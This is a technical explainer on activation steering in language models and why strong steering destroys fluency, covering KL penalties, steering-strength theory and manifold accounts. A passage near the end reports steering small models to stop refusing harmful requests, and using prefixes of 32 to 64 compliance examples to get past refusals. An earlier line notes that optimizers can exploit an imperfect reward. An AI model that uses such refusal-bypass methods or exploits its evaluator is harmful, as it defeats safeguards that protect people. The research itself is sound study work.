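# Why pushing a language model's activations off their training distribution damages fluency, and the penalties used to prevent it

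## How steering works and what it means for text to stay fluent

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, on the way to each word. Activation steering changes these numbers during generation to move the text toward a topic, tone or behaviour, without changing the model's parameters. A modest change can make the model bring up a subject more often, but a large one often ruins the writing. When Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, steered the small open model SmolLM3-3B toward the concept "carrot", it kept repeating the sentence "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot".

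By one standard this is a success, because the text is about carrots, but it is useless. Researchers who want strong control without this result need to find out what breaks inside the model when the change is large, and whether a term in the loss function (the quantity an optimizer tries to make small) can prevent the breakage without giving up the control. Such a term, called a fluency penalty, increases the loss when the intervention makes the text less natural. The obvious reference for it is the unsteered model, meaning the same model run without the intervention. But the unsteered model doesn't write about carrots, so a penalty for departing from its way of writing also discourages text about carrots.

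### From activations to the next token

A language model writes one token, which is a word or a piece of a word, at a time. The model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the text so far. A sampling program draws a token according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities from the longer text.

In a transformer, the architecture of all the models discussed here, each token has a vector h, which in Llama 3.1 8B holds 4,096 numbers. The model passes h through a stack of blocks (32 of them in that model), and each block makes two additions:

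h ← h + Attention(Norm(h))

h ← h + FeedForward(Norm(h))

Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward part works on each token's vector separately. Each adds its output to h without overwriting it. The running sum is the residual stream, and its value at a given layer is called an activation, or hidden state. This additive design is convenient for steering because whatever someone adds to the stream at a middle layer is carried to the last layer, along with everything the later layers compute in response.

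Norm stands for a normalization layer, which rescales a vector to a standard size before the next component uses it. A common version divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then applies learned weights. Ignoring the weights, the vector (1, 1) already has the standard size. Adding 10 to the first entry gives (11, 1), whose root mean square is about 7.8, so normalization turns it into (1.41, 0.13). The second entry is now about an eighth of its former size, even though the push changed only the first. A strong push in one direction therefore shrinks everything else in the vector, including what it carried about the prompt. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that in the limit of very large pushes, the output no longer depends on the prompt.

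After the last block the model normalizes h once more and multiplies it by a matrix with one row per vocabulary token. This gives each token a score y, its logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(y(i)) / Σⱼ exp(y(j))

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to every logit leaves them unchanged. Suppose the vocabulary had just two tokens, "bread" with a logit of 2.2 and "carrot" with a logit of 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.9 and 0.1. If steering raises the logit of "carrot" by 2.2, the two tokens become equally likely. If it raises it by 4.4, the probability of "carrot" rises to about 0.9 and that of "bread" falls to about 0.1.

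Steering at one token also affects later tokens, because the model takes each token it generates as input. According to *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), steering changes both the distribution for the current token and the texts from which the model will compute all later ones. If the model writes "carrot" at the fifth token, it has to continue a text containing "carrot" at the sixth, and in most set-ups the same steering is applied there too. According to *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), activations can drift out of their natural range either because the steering is strong or because it accumulates over many tokens, and this drift leads to repetition and worse fluency.

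### The steering vector and where it comes from

The standard intervention fits on one line:

h ← h + αv

Here v is the steering vector, a direction that pushes the text toward the concept, and α is the steering strength. Steering also requires choosing a layer and the token positions at which to add the vector.

α alone doesn't show how strong the steering is. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *When is Your LLM Steerable?* that, on two of their three models, one kind of vector needed an α about twenty times as large as another kind to have a comparable effect. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) reports a measure that is easier to compare across setups, which is the length of the added vector αv divided by the average length of the residual stream at that layer. A value of 0.5 means the added vector is half as long as a typical activation.

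In one example from Fan and colleagues, the prompt is "What is machine learning?" and the target is a response that contains emojis. With too little steering, the model gives an ordinary definition without emojis. With a suitable amount, it gives a definition with emojis. With too much, it writes a row of emojis and no definition. Across all the models and vectors they tried, the success rate first rose and then fell as α increased.

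There are three usual ways to obtain the change. The simplest is to take a difference of means. Researchers run the model on texts that show the concept and on texts that don't, average each group's activations at one layer, and subtract the second average from the first.

v = mean(h on texts with the concept) − mean(h on texts without it)

Fan and colleagues used 50 texts of each kind, while Raj used matched pairs of opposed answers to the same question. This method computes v by averaging, without accounting for what the model will write after someone adds v to its activations. It has no loss function, so there is no obvious place for a fluency penalty.

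Another method is to train a classifier to recognise the concept, then move the activations along the gradient of its score, which is the direction that raises the score fastest. For a linear classifier on the activations, this direction is given by the classifier's weights and is the same for all activations. Fan and colleagues used such weights as a fixed v. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, instead recomputed the gradient at every token and took three to ten small steps along it. They changed the stored keys and values, from which attention draws information about earlier tokens, rather than the residual stream. A higher classifier score does not guarantee fluent text, and they warned that this procedure, "left unchecked", quickly leads to unrealistic text.

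The vector can also come from optimization against a reward. Entesari and colleagues optimize vectors separately for each prompt. The vectors start at zero, the model generates several responses, an external evaluator scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the vectors to make the better responses more likely. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) uses a method closer to ordinary training, in which reinforcement learning fits one vector for each layer while all other weights stay fixed. Entesari and colleagues call it "oversteering" when the vectors push activations away from those the model naturally produces and the text gets worse. They add that an imperfect reward can worsen the problem, because the optimizer may find outputs that exploit the evaluator without being any better.

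Classifier gradients and rewards come with an objective, to which a researcher can add a penalty. Some evidence suggests that having an objective helps in itself. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on two versions of Google's Gemma 2. They found that vectors computed from averages and similar statistics generally had worse side effects, for the same amount of control, than interventions fitted by an optimizer. They suggest this may be because an average does not constrain the resulting behaviour. Fitted interventions still had side effects, however, and for methods with an adjustable strength, side effects generally grew as control increased.

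### Measuring the distance from the unsteered model

The most common ingredient of a fluency penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. If p is the steered distribution over the next token and q the unsteered one, then

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ p(i) · ln( p(i) / q(i) )

It is zero when p and q agree, and very large when p gives substantial probability to a token to which q gives almost none.

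In the two-token example, the unsteered model gives "bread" 0.9 and "carrot" 0.1, and steering makes them equal. The divergence is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1), which is −0.29 + 0.80, or about 0.51. Doubling the push raises "carrot" to 0.9 and the divergence to 1.76, more than three times as much. The order of the two distributions also matters, since swapping p and q in the first case gives 0.37 instead of 0.51. For a whole response, Entesari and colleagues add up the divergences token by token and average the sum over the texts that the steered model would write.

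In this example, the entire 0.51 comes from making "carrot" more likely. The formula doesn't distinguish probability moving toward the target from probability moving toward nonsense, so a KL penalty can protect fluency only if a shift toward nonsense increases the penalty much more than a shift toward the target does. Whether it does has to be tested, and probably depends on the concept and the prompt.

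Each term in the sum compares the two distributions after the same preceding text. Once that text is "carrot, carrot, carrot", the unsteered model is also likely to continue with "carrot", so the divergence at those positions can be small. Most of the penalty for a repetitive loop may therefore fall on the few tokens that lead into it.

### Measuring fluency, and three ways to lose it

Fluency here means how natural and grammatical a text is, regardless of whether it shows the target concept. Four kinds of fluency measurement are common in papers on steering.

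Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, usually not the one being tested. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token that the model assigns to the text. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Distinct-n is the number of different runs of n consecutive words, divided by the length of the text. The type-token ratio is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. The carrot sentence has ten words, six of them different, so its ratio is 0.6. Ten copies in a row have a ratio of 0.06, and their 99 pairs of neighbouring words include only seven different ones.

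The remaining option is to have a judge rate the text. Dathathri and colleagues had people rate fluency from 1 to 5. Later studies mostly use another language model as the judge. Macocco and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both use a scale from 0 to 2, with separate ratings for fluency, for the presence of the concept (the concept score) and for relevance to the instruction. Separate ratings are useful because steering can damage a text in any of these respects, and no single number measures all three.

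Repetition, such as a loop of the word "carrot" or a row of emojis, is easy to detect by counting words. Perplexity can miss it completely because a loop is extremely predictable. Macocco and colleagues report a perplexity of 4.3 for a text that repeats "Carrots are carrot, carrots are carrot" and 17.5 for a well-formed sentence about a young rabbit who dreamed of the sun.

Incoherence is text that no longer makes sense, whether or not it loops. In one test in *Steerable by Design* (2026), doubling the strength of a difference-of-means vector on the model Pythia-2.8B raised the concept score from 0.50 to 0.82 but lowered the combined score for fluency and instruction-following from 1.01 to 0.25. At ten times the doubled strength, the combined score was 0.04, yet the concept score was still rising because the judge found traces of the concept in output that was no longer coherent language.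 Automatic measures do not reliably detect this breakdown. In experiments on Qwen2.5-7B in *Steering at the Source* (2026), a standard test of instruction-following missed its early stages, and perplexity tracked it only partly.

The last kind of damage is fluent text that ignores the prompt. In the study by Macocco and colleagues, a steered model asked to "Narrate a conflict" explained that people do this sport in pairs or groups and need to be able to skate on roller blades. The sentences are readable and mostly grammatical, with normal vocabulary, so a judge of fluency alone has no reason to mark them down. The judge in that study had instructions to disregard relevance. Steering can reduce relevance as much as it reduces coherence. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports an average topical relevance of 44.0 with steering, against 78.6 and 82.4 for two methods that only prompt the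 model, and coherence of 49.3, against about 88. Detecting this failure requires comparing the text with the prompt. A KL penalty makes that comparison, at least for the opening words, because the unsteered model receives the same prompt and would have begun to narrate a conflict.

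## What happens to next-token probabilities as steering gets stronger

In *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024) steered Llama 2 and Mistral models toward concepts such as humor and truthfulness. As the steering strength α grew, the probability that a response showed the concept levelled off roughly like tanh(α), while the logarithm of the perplexity that the steered model assigned to 128 ordinary conversations grew roughly like α². At high strengths the models wrote "gibberish". The researchers took both shapes from their plots and didn't derive them.

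Taimeskhanov and colleagues (ICML 2026) derive both shapes from a simplified language model. Their derivation also explains why the second shape holds only for small α, and it shows fairly concretely how steering can override grammar.

### A model simple enough to solve

The simplified model divides the vocabulary into concepts, which are non-overlapping sets of tokens. In one example, the vocabulary has nine letters and three concepts: lowercase (a, b, c), uppercase (A, B, C) and Greek (α, β, γ). A context is a string from a single concept, such as "aab", and the next token can come from any of the three concepts.

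Each context has its own vector h, which training can set to any value, and a matrix W turns h directly into logits. The model has no attention or layers. The steering vector v is a difference of means, as in the previous section, and the steered logits are W(h + αv).

The analysis rests mainly on two assumptions. The first is that a token's probability depends on the context only through the context's concept, and is higher when the token and context share a concept. The second is that training is perfect, so the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in its training data.

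Much of this setup is unrealistic. Real texts mix concepts, and a concept like lying has no vocabulary of its own, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge. The model is defined only on contexts from its training data, so it has no output for a new prompt. They defend the assumption of perfect training by arguing that language models memorize much of their data, but almost every long context in a real corpus occurs only once, so a model that matched those frequencies would have memorized the whole corpus.

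In return, the effect of steering has an exact formula. In a perfectly trained model each logit is ln p(z | c), the log-probability of token z after context c, plus a constant that softmax ignores. Since W is linear, adding αv to h adds α·M(z) to the logit of token z, where

M(z) = mean of ln p(z | c) over contexts with the concept − mean of ln p(z | c) over contexts without it

This is the token's log-odds. It is positive for tokens that are typical of the concept, and zero or negative for all others. The steered probability is then

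p_α(z | c) = p(z | c) · exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′ | c) · exp(αM(z′))

where the sum runs over all tokens z′. Steering multiplies each token's old probability by exp(αM(z)) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

### Most tokens rise and then fall

Suppose the target concept consists of "carrot" and "vegetable", and the only other concept consists of "bread" and "flour". After a text about baking, the model gives the four words probabilities of 0.02, 0.08, 0.60 and 0.30. After a text about vegetables it gives them 0.50, 0.40, 0.06 and 0.04. "Carrot" is 25 times as likely in the second case, so its log-odds are ln 25, or about 3.2. The others have 1.6, −2.3 and −2.0. Steering the baking text toward vegetables gives these probabilities:

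| α | carrot | vegetable | bread | flour | carrot or vegetable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.14 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | > 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.01 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | > 0.99 |

At α = 1, the model continues the baking text exactly as it would continue a text about vegetables, because v is the difference between the two. Above α = 1, the next-token probabilities don't match any text in the training data. Further steering can add little to the concept's probability, which is already 90%, and mostly moves probability from "vegetable" to "carrot".

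"Vegetable" peaks at about 0.41, near α = 0.86, and then declines even though it belongs to the target concept. The first theorem in the paper establishes that this is the normal case. The rate at which a token's probability changes with α is

p_α(z | c) · (M(z) − M̄(α))

where M̄(α) is the average log-odds under the steered probabilities. A token gains while its log-odds are above the average and loses once they are below it. The average itself keeps rising, because steering moves probability toward tokens with high log-odds (its rate of increase is the variance of M). So it overtakes one token after another. Only the tokens with the highest log-odds of all keep rising forever, and only those with the lowest fall throughout.

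Tokens outside the concept have lower log-odds than tokens inside it, so their probabilities peak at lower steering strengths. Taimeskhanov and colleagues infer that there is a "sweet spot", a range of strengths at which off-target tokens are already losing probability but a few dominant tokens have not yet displaced the target tokens. They take the variation in these peaks across contexts as a reason to adapt the steering strength α to the prompt.

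The formula also suggests how strong steering breaks sentences. Only p(z | c) carries information about what fits at this point in the text, because the factor exp(αM(z)) is the same in every context. Suppose the sentence requires "of" next. Let "of" have nearly all the probability and log-odds of 0, and let "carrot" have a probability of one in a million. (This goes beyond the two-concept example, but the formula needs only the linear decoder and perfect training.) Steering multiplies the weight of "carrot" by 25 for each unit of α. The sentence usually stays grammatical up to α = 3, where the probability of "carrot" is still only about 0.015, but it breaks quite suddenly after that, as the probability rises to 0.28 at α = 4 and 0.91 at α = 5.

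### The concept's probability follows an S-curve

Adding up the probabilities of all the target tokens gives P, the probability that the next token belongs to the concept. The second theorem states that

ln( P(α) / (1 − P(α)) ) = r + ν(α)

where r is the value without steering. The slope of ν is the average log-odds of the target tokens minus the average log-odds of all other tokens, with both averages taken under the steered probabilities. For the target concept this difference is always positive, so P never falls. If the slope were constant, P would be exactly a logistic curve, the S-shape that rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. In the carrot example the slope increases from about 4.1 to 5.2, which is close enough to constant that the two would be hard to tell apart on a plot. Since tanh is a logistic curve stretched and shifted, this agrees with what von Rütte and colleagues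 saw.

A concept other than the steered one loses all its probability as α goes to positive or negative infinity, provided its tokens have neither the highest nor the lowest log-odds in the vocabulary. (The paper's commentary describes such a concept as returning to its unsteered probability, but the paper's formula and proof give zero.) In an earlier theorem by Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), off-target concepts stay constant, under the stronger assumption that concept directions are orthogonal. Taimeskhanov and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in assumptions and definitions, and add that experiments could easily miss the changes. If a concept's words are too improbable to be sampled, their probability can change a lot without affecting the text.

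*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives the S-curve differently. It assumes that an activation is a weighted sum of nearly orthogonal concept vectors. Under this assumption, adding m times one of these vectors changes the log-odds between that concept and its alternative in proportion to m, which would make the curve exactly logistic.

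*Time in the Residual Stream* (2026), which studies how models represent short and long time horizons, fits two-parameter logistic (S-shaped) curves to steering sweeps, with a median R² of 0.99999 over 468 fits. The curves describe the output of a probe, a classifier that detects a concept from the activations, applied at the last layer, so they are only indirect evidence about next-token probabilities. If the probe passes a linear score through a sigmoid, as probes commonly do, part of the S-shape comes from the probe. A probe can also assign near-certain probability to a concept when the text has stopped making sense.

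### The cost grows with the square of α, at first

The third theorem is about cross-entropy, which is the logarithm of perplexity. For small α, steering raises it by

ΔCE(α) ≈ ½ · Var(M) · α²

Here Var(M) is the variance of the log-odds over next tokens drawn from the unsteered model, averaged over contexts. There is no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible cross-entropy on its training data, so the slope at α = 0 is zero and a small step in either direction raises the cross-entropy. The increase depends on the variance because a factor that was the same for every token would cancel in the softmax. Steering therefore raises cross-entropy more when the plausible next tokens have very different log-odds.

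If the model were perfectly trained, this increase would equal the KL divergence KL(unsteered ‖ steered), averaged over contexts. For small α, this is nearly equal to KL(steered ‖ unsteered) because both have the same quadratic approximation, which Entesari and colleagues also use in their Fisher penalty.

In the carrot example, the variance after the baking text is 1.60, so the formula gives an increase of 0.80·α². At α = 0.1 the formula gives 0.008, close to the exact value of 0.009. At α = 1 it gives 0.80, but the exact value is 1.79. The approximation is therefore already poor when the steering is strong enough to have the intended effect.

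Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily degrades performance. This is true for predicting ordinary text, but that task is a poor measure of fluency. At α = 1, the steered model in the example writes naturally, exactly like a model that has been given text about vegetables, yet its cross-entropy on baking texts has risen by 1.79. That increase includes the effect of the intended change of subject. A KL penalty has the same problem.

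### Why very strong steering erases the prompt

Normalization keeps cross-entropy bounded in a real transformer as α increases, whereas in the simplified model it would rise without limit.

Every block after the intervention normalizes the residual stream before reading it, so its input has a standard size however large α is. Attention forms weighted averages of vectors computed from such inputs, and the feed-forward part is a continuous function of one, so the output of each block stays below some fixed size. Let R(α) be the sum of everything the later blocks add. It may depend on the prompt and on α in complicated ways, but its size has a ceiling. The vector that reaches the end of the model is

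h + αv + R(α)

The last normalization divides this by its length. As α grows, αv grows with it while h and R(α) do not, so their share of the total shrinks toward zero, roughly in proportion to 1/α. What is left is the normalized steering vector, and the logits approach

y(α) → Norm(v) · Wᵀ

Neither h nor anything else that depends on the prompt appears in this expression. For very negative α, the limit is the same with −v in place of v. The proof covers steering at every position of the prompt, with a v that isn't zero. (For versions of normalization that first subtract the mean, v must also not have all its entries equal.)

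A two-dimensional case shows how fast this happens. Suppose that two prompts give the states (3, 4) and (3, −4), and that steering adds α(1, 0) to both. The first coordinate is the concept and the second is what distinguishes the prompts. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and −1 for opposite ones, is

((3 + α)² − 16) / ((3 + α)² + 16)

Let the second coordinate also decide between two tokens, "yes" and "no", with rows (0, 1) and (0, −1) in W. Without steering, the first prompt leads to "yes" with a probability of 0.91 and the second leads to "no" with the same probability. Leaving out later layers and learned weights, steering changes this as follows:

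| α | α relative to the length of the state | cosine similarity | probability of "yes" after the first prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.28 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.55 |

As normalization shrinks the second coordinate, a choice the model used to make with some confidence becomes nearly 50/50. The model would also become less confident in choices of tense, number or topic that depend on the earlier text.

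Adding a vector also makes the state longer, from 5 to about 53 at α = 50. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering* reports that, in seven language models, concepts depend mainly on a state's angle, but its length still affects how stable steering is. The derivation suggests that one reason is that later blocks make limited contributions, which barely change a very long state, so those blocks can't repair much. Von Rütte and colleagues avoided that problem by scaling each steered state back to its original length, but this doesn't change the angle between two steered states, and their models still produced gibberish.

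### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B, with versions of GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 2 and Mistral in between. They used twelve concepts: apathetic, depression, evil, humorous, impolite, joy, lying, optimistic, math, coding, medical and sycophancy. For each concept, Gemma 3 12B wrote 500 texts showing it. These were contrasted with either 500 texts showing the opposite concept or 500 that the model under test wrote from an empty prompt. They usually steered a middle layer, at all prompt positions.

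Plots of the eight tokens most likely at α = 200 show that, as α increases from 0, most rise in probability and then fall, while a few keep rising. The same pattern appeared when steering only the last token and when using a vector built from just ten pairs of texts. Because the tokens were chosen by their probability at the highest steering strength, the plots mostly leave out the many tokens that peak early.

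The tokens that dominate at α = 200 are clearly related to the concept. For joy they include "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", for medical "cardiovascular" and "diagnostic", and for sycophancy "brilliant" and "impeccable". This fits the limit formula, in which the most likely tokens are those whose rows in W align best with the normalized v. Steering an early layer worked less well, and the dominant tokens were often unrelated to the concept. The tokens with the most extreme log-odds should also dominate. They do when the last layer is steered, but generally not when a middle layer is, where the simplified model leaves out all later computation.

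Cross-entropy gives the cleanest results. On a million tokens of FineWeb, a large collection of web text, its curves were U-shaped around α = 0 and flattened out at large strengths in either direction. The quadratic growth that von Rütte and colleagues observed therefore describes only the bottom of the curve. The increase in cross-entropy at the plateau is large. In slides from a February 2026 talk on the work of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the axis for this increase runs to about 30 for GPT-2, 40 for Gemma 3 1B and 15 for Qwen 3 4B. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would give a cross-entropy of only 10.8. A model near the top of that scale does much worse than uniform guessing because it puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens that are almost always wrong.

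The prediction that the concept's presence would follow an S-curve was the least accurate. At each strength the researchers sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts and used Gemma 3 12B to judge whether the concept was present. They describe the prediction as "more often true than false". It was more accurate for joy than for lying, and less accurate for early layers and for Llama 2. In some failures, the most likely token over a range of strengths was a punctuation mark such as a dash or a full stop, and the output degenerated without mentioning the concept. In others, the judge had misclassified completions. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B toward evil, the measured presence of the concept rose, dipped, then rose again. The early rise came from words like "cold" and "sad", which the judge had counted as evil, and a stricter judge prompt removed most of it.

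The original prompt for the judge accepted any word linked to the concept, even in a text that made no sense. A text that just repeats "murderous" therefore counts as a success, so the success rate can follow an S-curve even if the output has collapsed completely. *What Can We Actually Steer?* used automated evaluators to score how strongly each response expressed a trait. Expression rose at low strengths, peaked, and then declined for most traits, while coherence and relevance fell steadily toward zero over the same range. The results may differ largely because the responses were graded differently. In the theory, P is the probability that the next token belongs to the concept, and a text can be full of such tokens without expressing anything.

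Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose using the theory to narrow the search for a good α. Their method first finds the largest strength at which the output still depends on the prompt and a few tokens don't yet dominate. Below that ceiling, it picks the strength that gives the most concept for an acceptable rise in cross-entropy. This takes fewer trials than testing every strength, but it relies on cross-entropy, which is an imperfect measure of fluency, and the ceiling may be too high to help much.

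### Text breaks down long before the limit

The prompt-independent limit describes infinite α, but real models fail at much smaller values. A raw α doesn't show how strong the steering is, so *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) expresses strength as a fraction of the activation's length and tests values from 0 to 1. The α of 200 above is not such a fraction, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues raised α to 2,000 when they first scaled v to a standard length.

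*Steerable by Design* finds that nearly all fluency is gone at a strength of 2 on the relative scale, for every model and method it tested. Those tests subtracted the vector to cancel a concept. In the two-dimensional example, a strength of 2 still leaves the two prompts easy to tell apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.83. Two dimensions are a poor stand-in for several thousand, but the comparison suggests that a model can lose its fluency while its activations still differ clearly between prompts.

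Studies that use raw values also find early breakdown, at points that vary with the model and the set-up. In *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026), fewer than 20% of Llama 3.1 8B's outputs were degenerate for α between −2.5 and 2.5. Depending on the condition, the share was 17.6% to 25.6% at α = 6 and 25.2% to 57.2% at α = −6. The model broke down at α = 20 and above. Mistral 7B had a narrower stable range than Llama. The choice of token positions matters at least as much. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) reports the highest strengths that could be used before the text became corrupted. For both the Gemma and the Llama model, the limit was 5 when steering all prompt tokens and 3 when steering every prompt and output token. When steering only the last prompt token, the limit was 50 for Gemma and 80 for Llama.

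Theory and practice differ partly because the three theorems cover only the next token after a fixed context, so they can't represent repetition that starts from a single misplaced word. At α = 4 in the earlier example, the model produces "carrot" instead of "of" about a quarter of the time. That is a moderate error for one prediction, but a paragraph has dozens of positions where a similar error can occur.

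The other part may lie in the layers between the intervention and the output. *Why Steering Works* (2026) measures preference for the concept and usefulness of the text on a common log-odds scale, and likewise finds that stronger control raises preference and lowers usefulness. It attributes most of the loss in usefulness to activations leaving the activation manifold, the region from which the model can generate valid text. The simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues has no such region, because its matrix W converts any vector into probabilities and there are no later layers that could process an unusual vector badly.

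## Testing whether steered activations really leave the model's normal range

Training fits a model's later layers to the activations that its training texts produce. If steering produces activations unlike any of these, the later layers may respond unpredictably and the text may become incoherent. Researchers often explain the loss of fluency this way.

The explanation combines three claims: that steered activations are unusual, that the later layers process unusual activations poorly, and that this poor processing damages the text. Each claim can be true even if the next is false. For example, whatever is unusual about an activation might not affect the later layers, or the text might get worse for some other reason.

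### No prompt produces a steered activation

In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that, under certain assumptions, there is zero probability that any prompt could produce a given steered activation.

The proof uses the fact that a model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length has a finite number of possible prompts. At any one layer, these prompts produce a finite number of activations, which are isolated points in a continuous space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Steering adds a vector to one of these points, and a prompt could produce the resulting activation only if it landed exactly on another of them.

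To make this rigorous, they consider the squared distance between the steered activation and the activation h′ that some candidate prompt produces:

g = ‖h′ − (h + αv)‖²

In a transformer with smooth nonlinearities, g is a real-analytic function of the model's parameters, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. So if the two activations differ for even one setting of the parameters, parameters drawn at random from a continuous distribution have zero probability of making them equal. Because the number of prompts is finite, this holds for all prompts at once.

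The theorem has three versions. The first covers random steering vectors. The second covers difference-of-means vectors computed from at least two texts of each kind, which need a separate proof because v then also depends on the parameters. The third shows that if a vector is chosen to force a match at one token, the match almost surely fails at the next token.

The theorems assume smooth nonlinearities, random initial parameters and exact arithmetic. Mishra and colleagues extend them to trained models using an earlier result by Nikolaou and colleagues, that different prompts still have different activations after any finite number of training steps. Real models round their numbers, which makes exact matches possible in principle, but an experiment on a model with 4-bit weights gave similar results to the others.

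The theorems settle whether steered activations are unusual in one very strict sense, but they don't explain damage to the text, because they hold for every nonzero steering strength, including strengths far too small to change a single word. Fluency presumably depends on how far a steered activation is from ordinary ones, which Mishra and colleagues leave for future work.

Their experiments also show that steering can produce activations that no prompt could reach without making the text unreadable. They used SipIt, an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations. It tries vocabulary tokens in the first position until one reproduces the recorded activation, keeps that token, and moves on to the next position. They tested three models with up to about a billion parameters, steering them either to stop refusing harmful requests or to adopt an "evil" persona, with ten prompts for each.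 SipIt recovered the prompts from ordinary activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token every time. The steered models could still write readable text. For example, when asked how to get ahead in a career, the "evil" Llama 3.2 1B advised against wasting time on mediocre people.

When the researchers took the nearest token at each position instead of requiring an exact match, they mostly got the original prompt back, even at high steering strengths. This is less surprising than it looks. The steered activation is closer to another prompt's activation h′ than to the original h only if

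2α · v·(h′ − h) > ‖h′ − h‖²

This rarely happens if the activations of different tokens differ mostly in directions unrelated to v. The test also compares activations before normalization shrinks the prompt's contribution, so it may recover a prompt that later layers can no longer use well.

In a further experiment, the researchers looked for prompts that imitate steering by putting up to 64 examples of compliance with harmful requests before the test request. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama 3.2 1B often stopped refusing, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. These distances are hard to interpret because a long prefix changes activations for many reasons, but the model can evidently produce similar behaviour through more than one internal process.

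### A decay factor that is assumed

*Why Steering Works* proposes a formula for how the later layers respond to unusual activations. The paper assumes that, for inputs the model handles well, a layer's activations lie with high probability on or near a low-dimensional set, the activation manifold. It also assumes that every activation has a validity between 0 and 1, which describes how reliably the remaining layers can decode it and never increases with distance from the manifold. D(m) is the average validity at steering strength m. The paper assumes that D(m) falls as m moves away from zero and that this fall causes most of the damage.

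So the paper doesn't derive the claim that the later layers mishandle unusual activations. It starts from that claim and chooses a convenient curve for D:

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₊)² / L₊)^(−p₊) for m ≥ 0

Negative m has its own three constants. The steering line is supposed to cross the manifold at m₊, L₊ sets how far an activation can move before validity drops much, and p₊ sets how steep the drop is. The log-odds that the model prefers the concept, and the log-odds that its answer is useful, are then

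preference = (a·m + b) · Dₚ(m) + c

usefulness = u · Dᵤ(m) + w

Preference first rises in a straight line, because steering moves the activation toward the concept, then levels off and falls as validity drops. For example, with m₊ = 0, L₊ = 4, p₊ = 1, a = 1 and the other constants in the preference formula at zero, validity is 0.8 at m = 1, 0.5 at m = 2 and 0.2 at m = 4. Preference at these strengths is 0.8, 1.0 and 0.8, so doubling the steering from 2 to 4 lowers it.

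The curves fit well. The researchers tested Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B on three datasets, using steering vectors and two ways of changing the weights. Averaged over the datasets, R² was 0.94 to 0.99 for preference and 0.98 to 0.99 for usefulness. The lowest R² for any single fit was 0.83.

These fits are weak evidence for the manifold, though. The usefulness formula has eight adjustable constants and the preference formula has nine, which is a lot for fitting a smooth curve with one hump. The researchers infer m₊ and L₊ from the output curves, without locating the manifold in activation space. The formulas also let preference and usefulness have different decay factors, although each activation should have only one validity. Fitting D to usefulness and then using the same D to predict preference would be a much stronger test.

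The measure of usefulness is also narrow. Each question has two fixed answers, one with the concept and one without, and usefulness is the total probability the model gives them. A model that would write a third, equally good answer is scored as less useful.

Both measured curves level off at high steering strengths, as the formula predicts. But normalization alone makes the output approach a fixed limit as steering grows, so the curves would level off even in a model with no activation manifold. The paper lists as a limitation that the manifold assumption may fail for very large or diverse models.

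It also proposes a training loss, SPLIT, meant to raise preference while delaying the loss of usefulness. If Lₚ and Lₙ are the cross-entropies of the answers with and without the concept, the loss is

λₚLₚ + λₙLₙ + γ · max(0, θ − (Lₙ − Lₚ))

The first two terms keep both answers probable, and the last adds a penalty until the answer with the concept is ahead by a margin θ. On a benchmark that combines concept, instruction-following and fluency scores on a scale from 0 to 2, steering vectors trained this way scored 1.65 on both models, compared with 1.56 and 1.64 for the best competing vectors. The loss doesn't refer to the manifold, so these scores don't show that the manifold account is right.

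### Two routes between the same endpoints

A more direct test moves an activation between the same two points by two routes, one that stays near ordinary activations and one that doesn't. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Llama 3.1 8B with questions about weekdays ("What day is four days after Monday?"), months, letters of the alphabet and ages.

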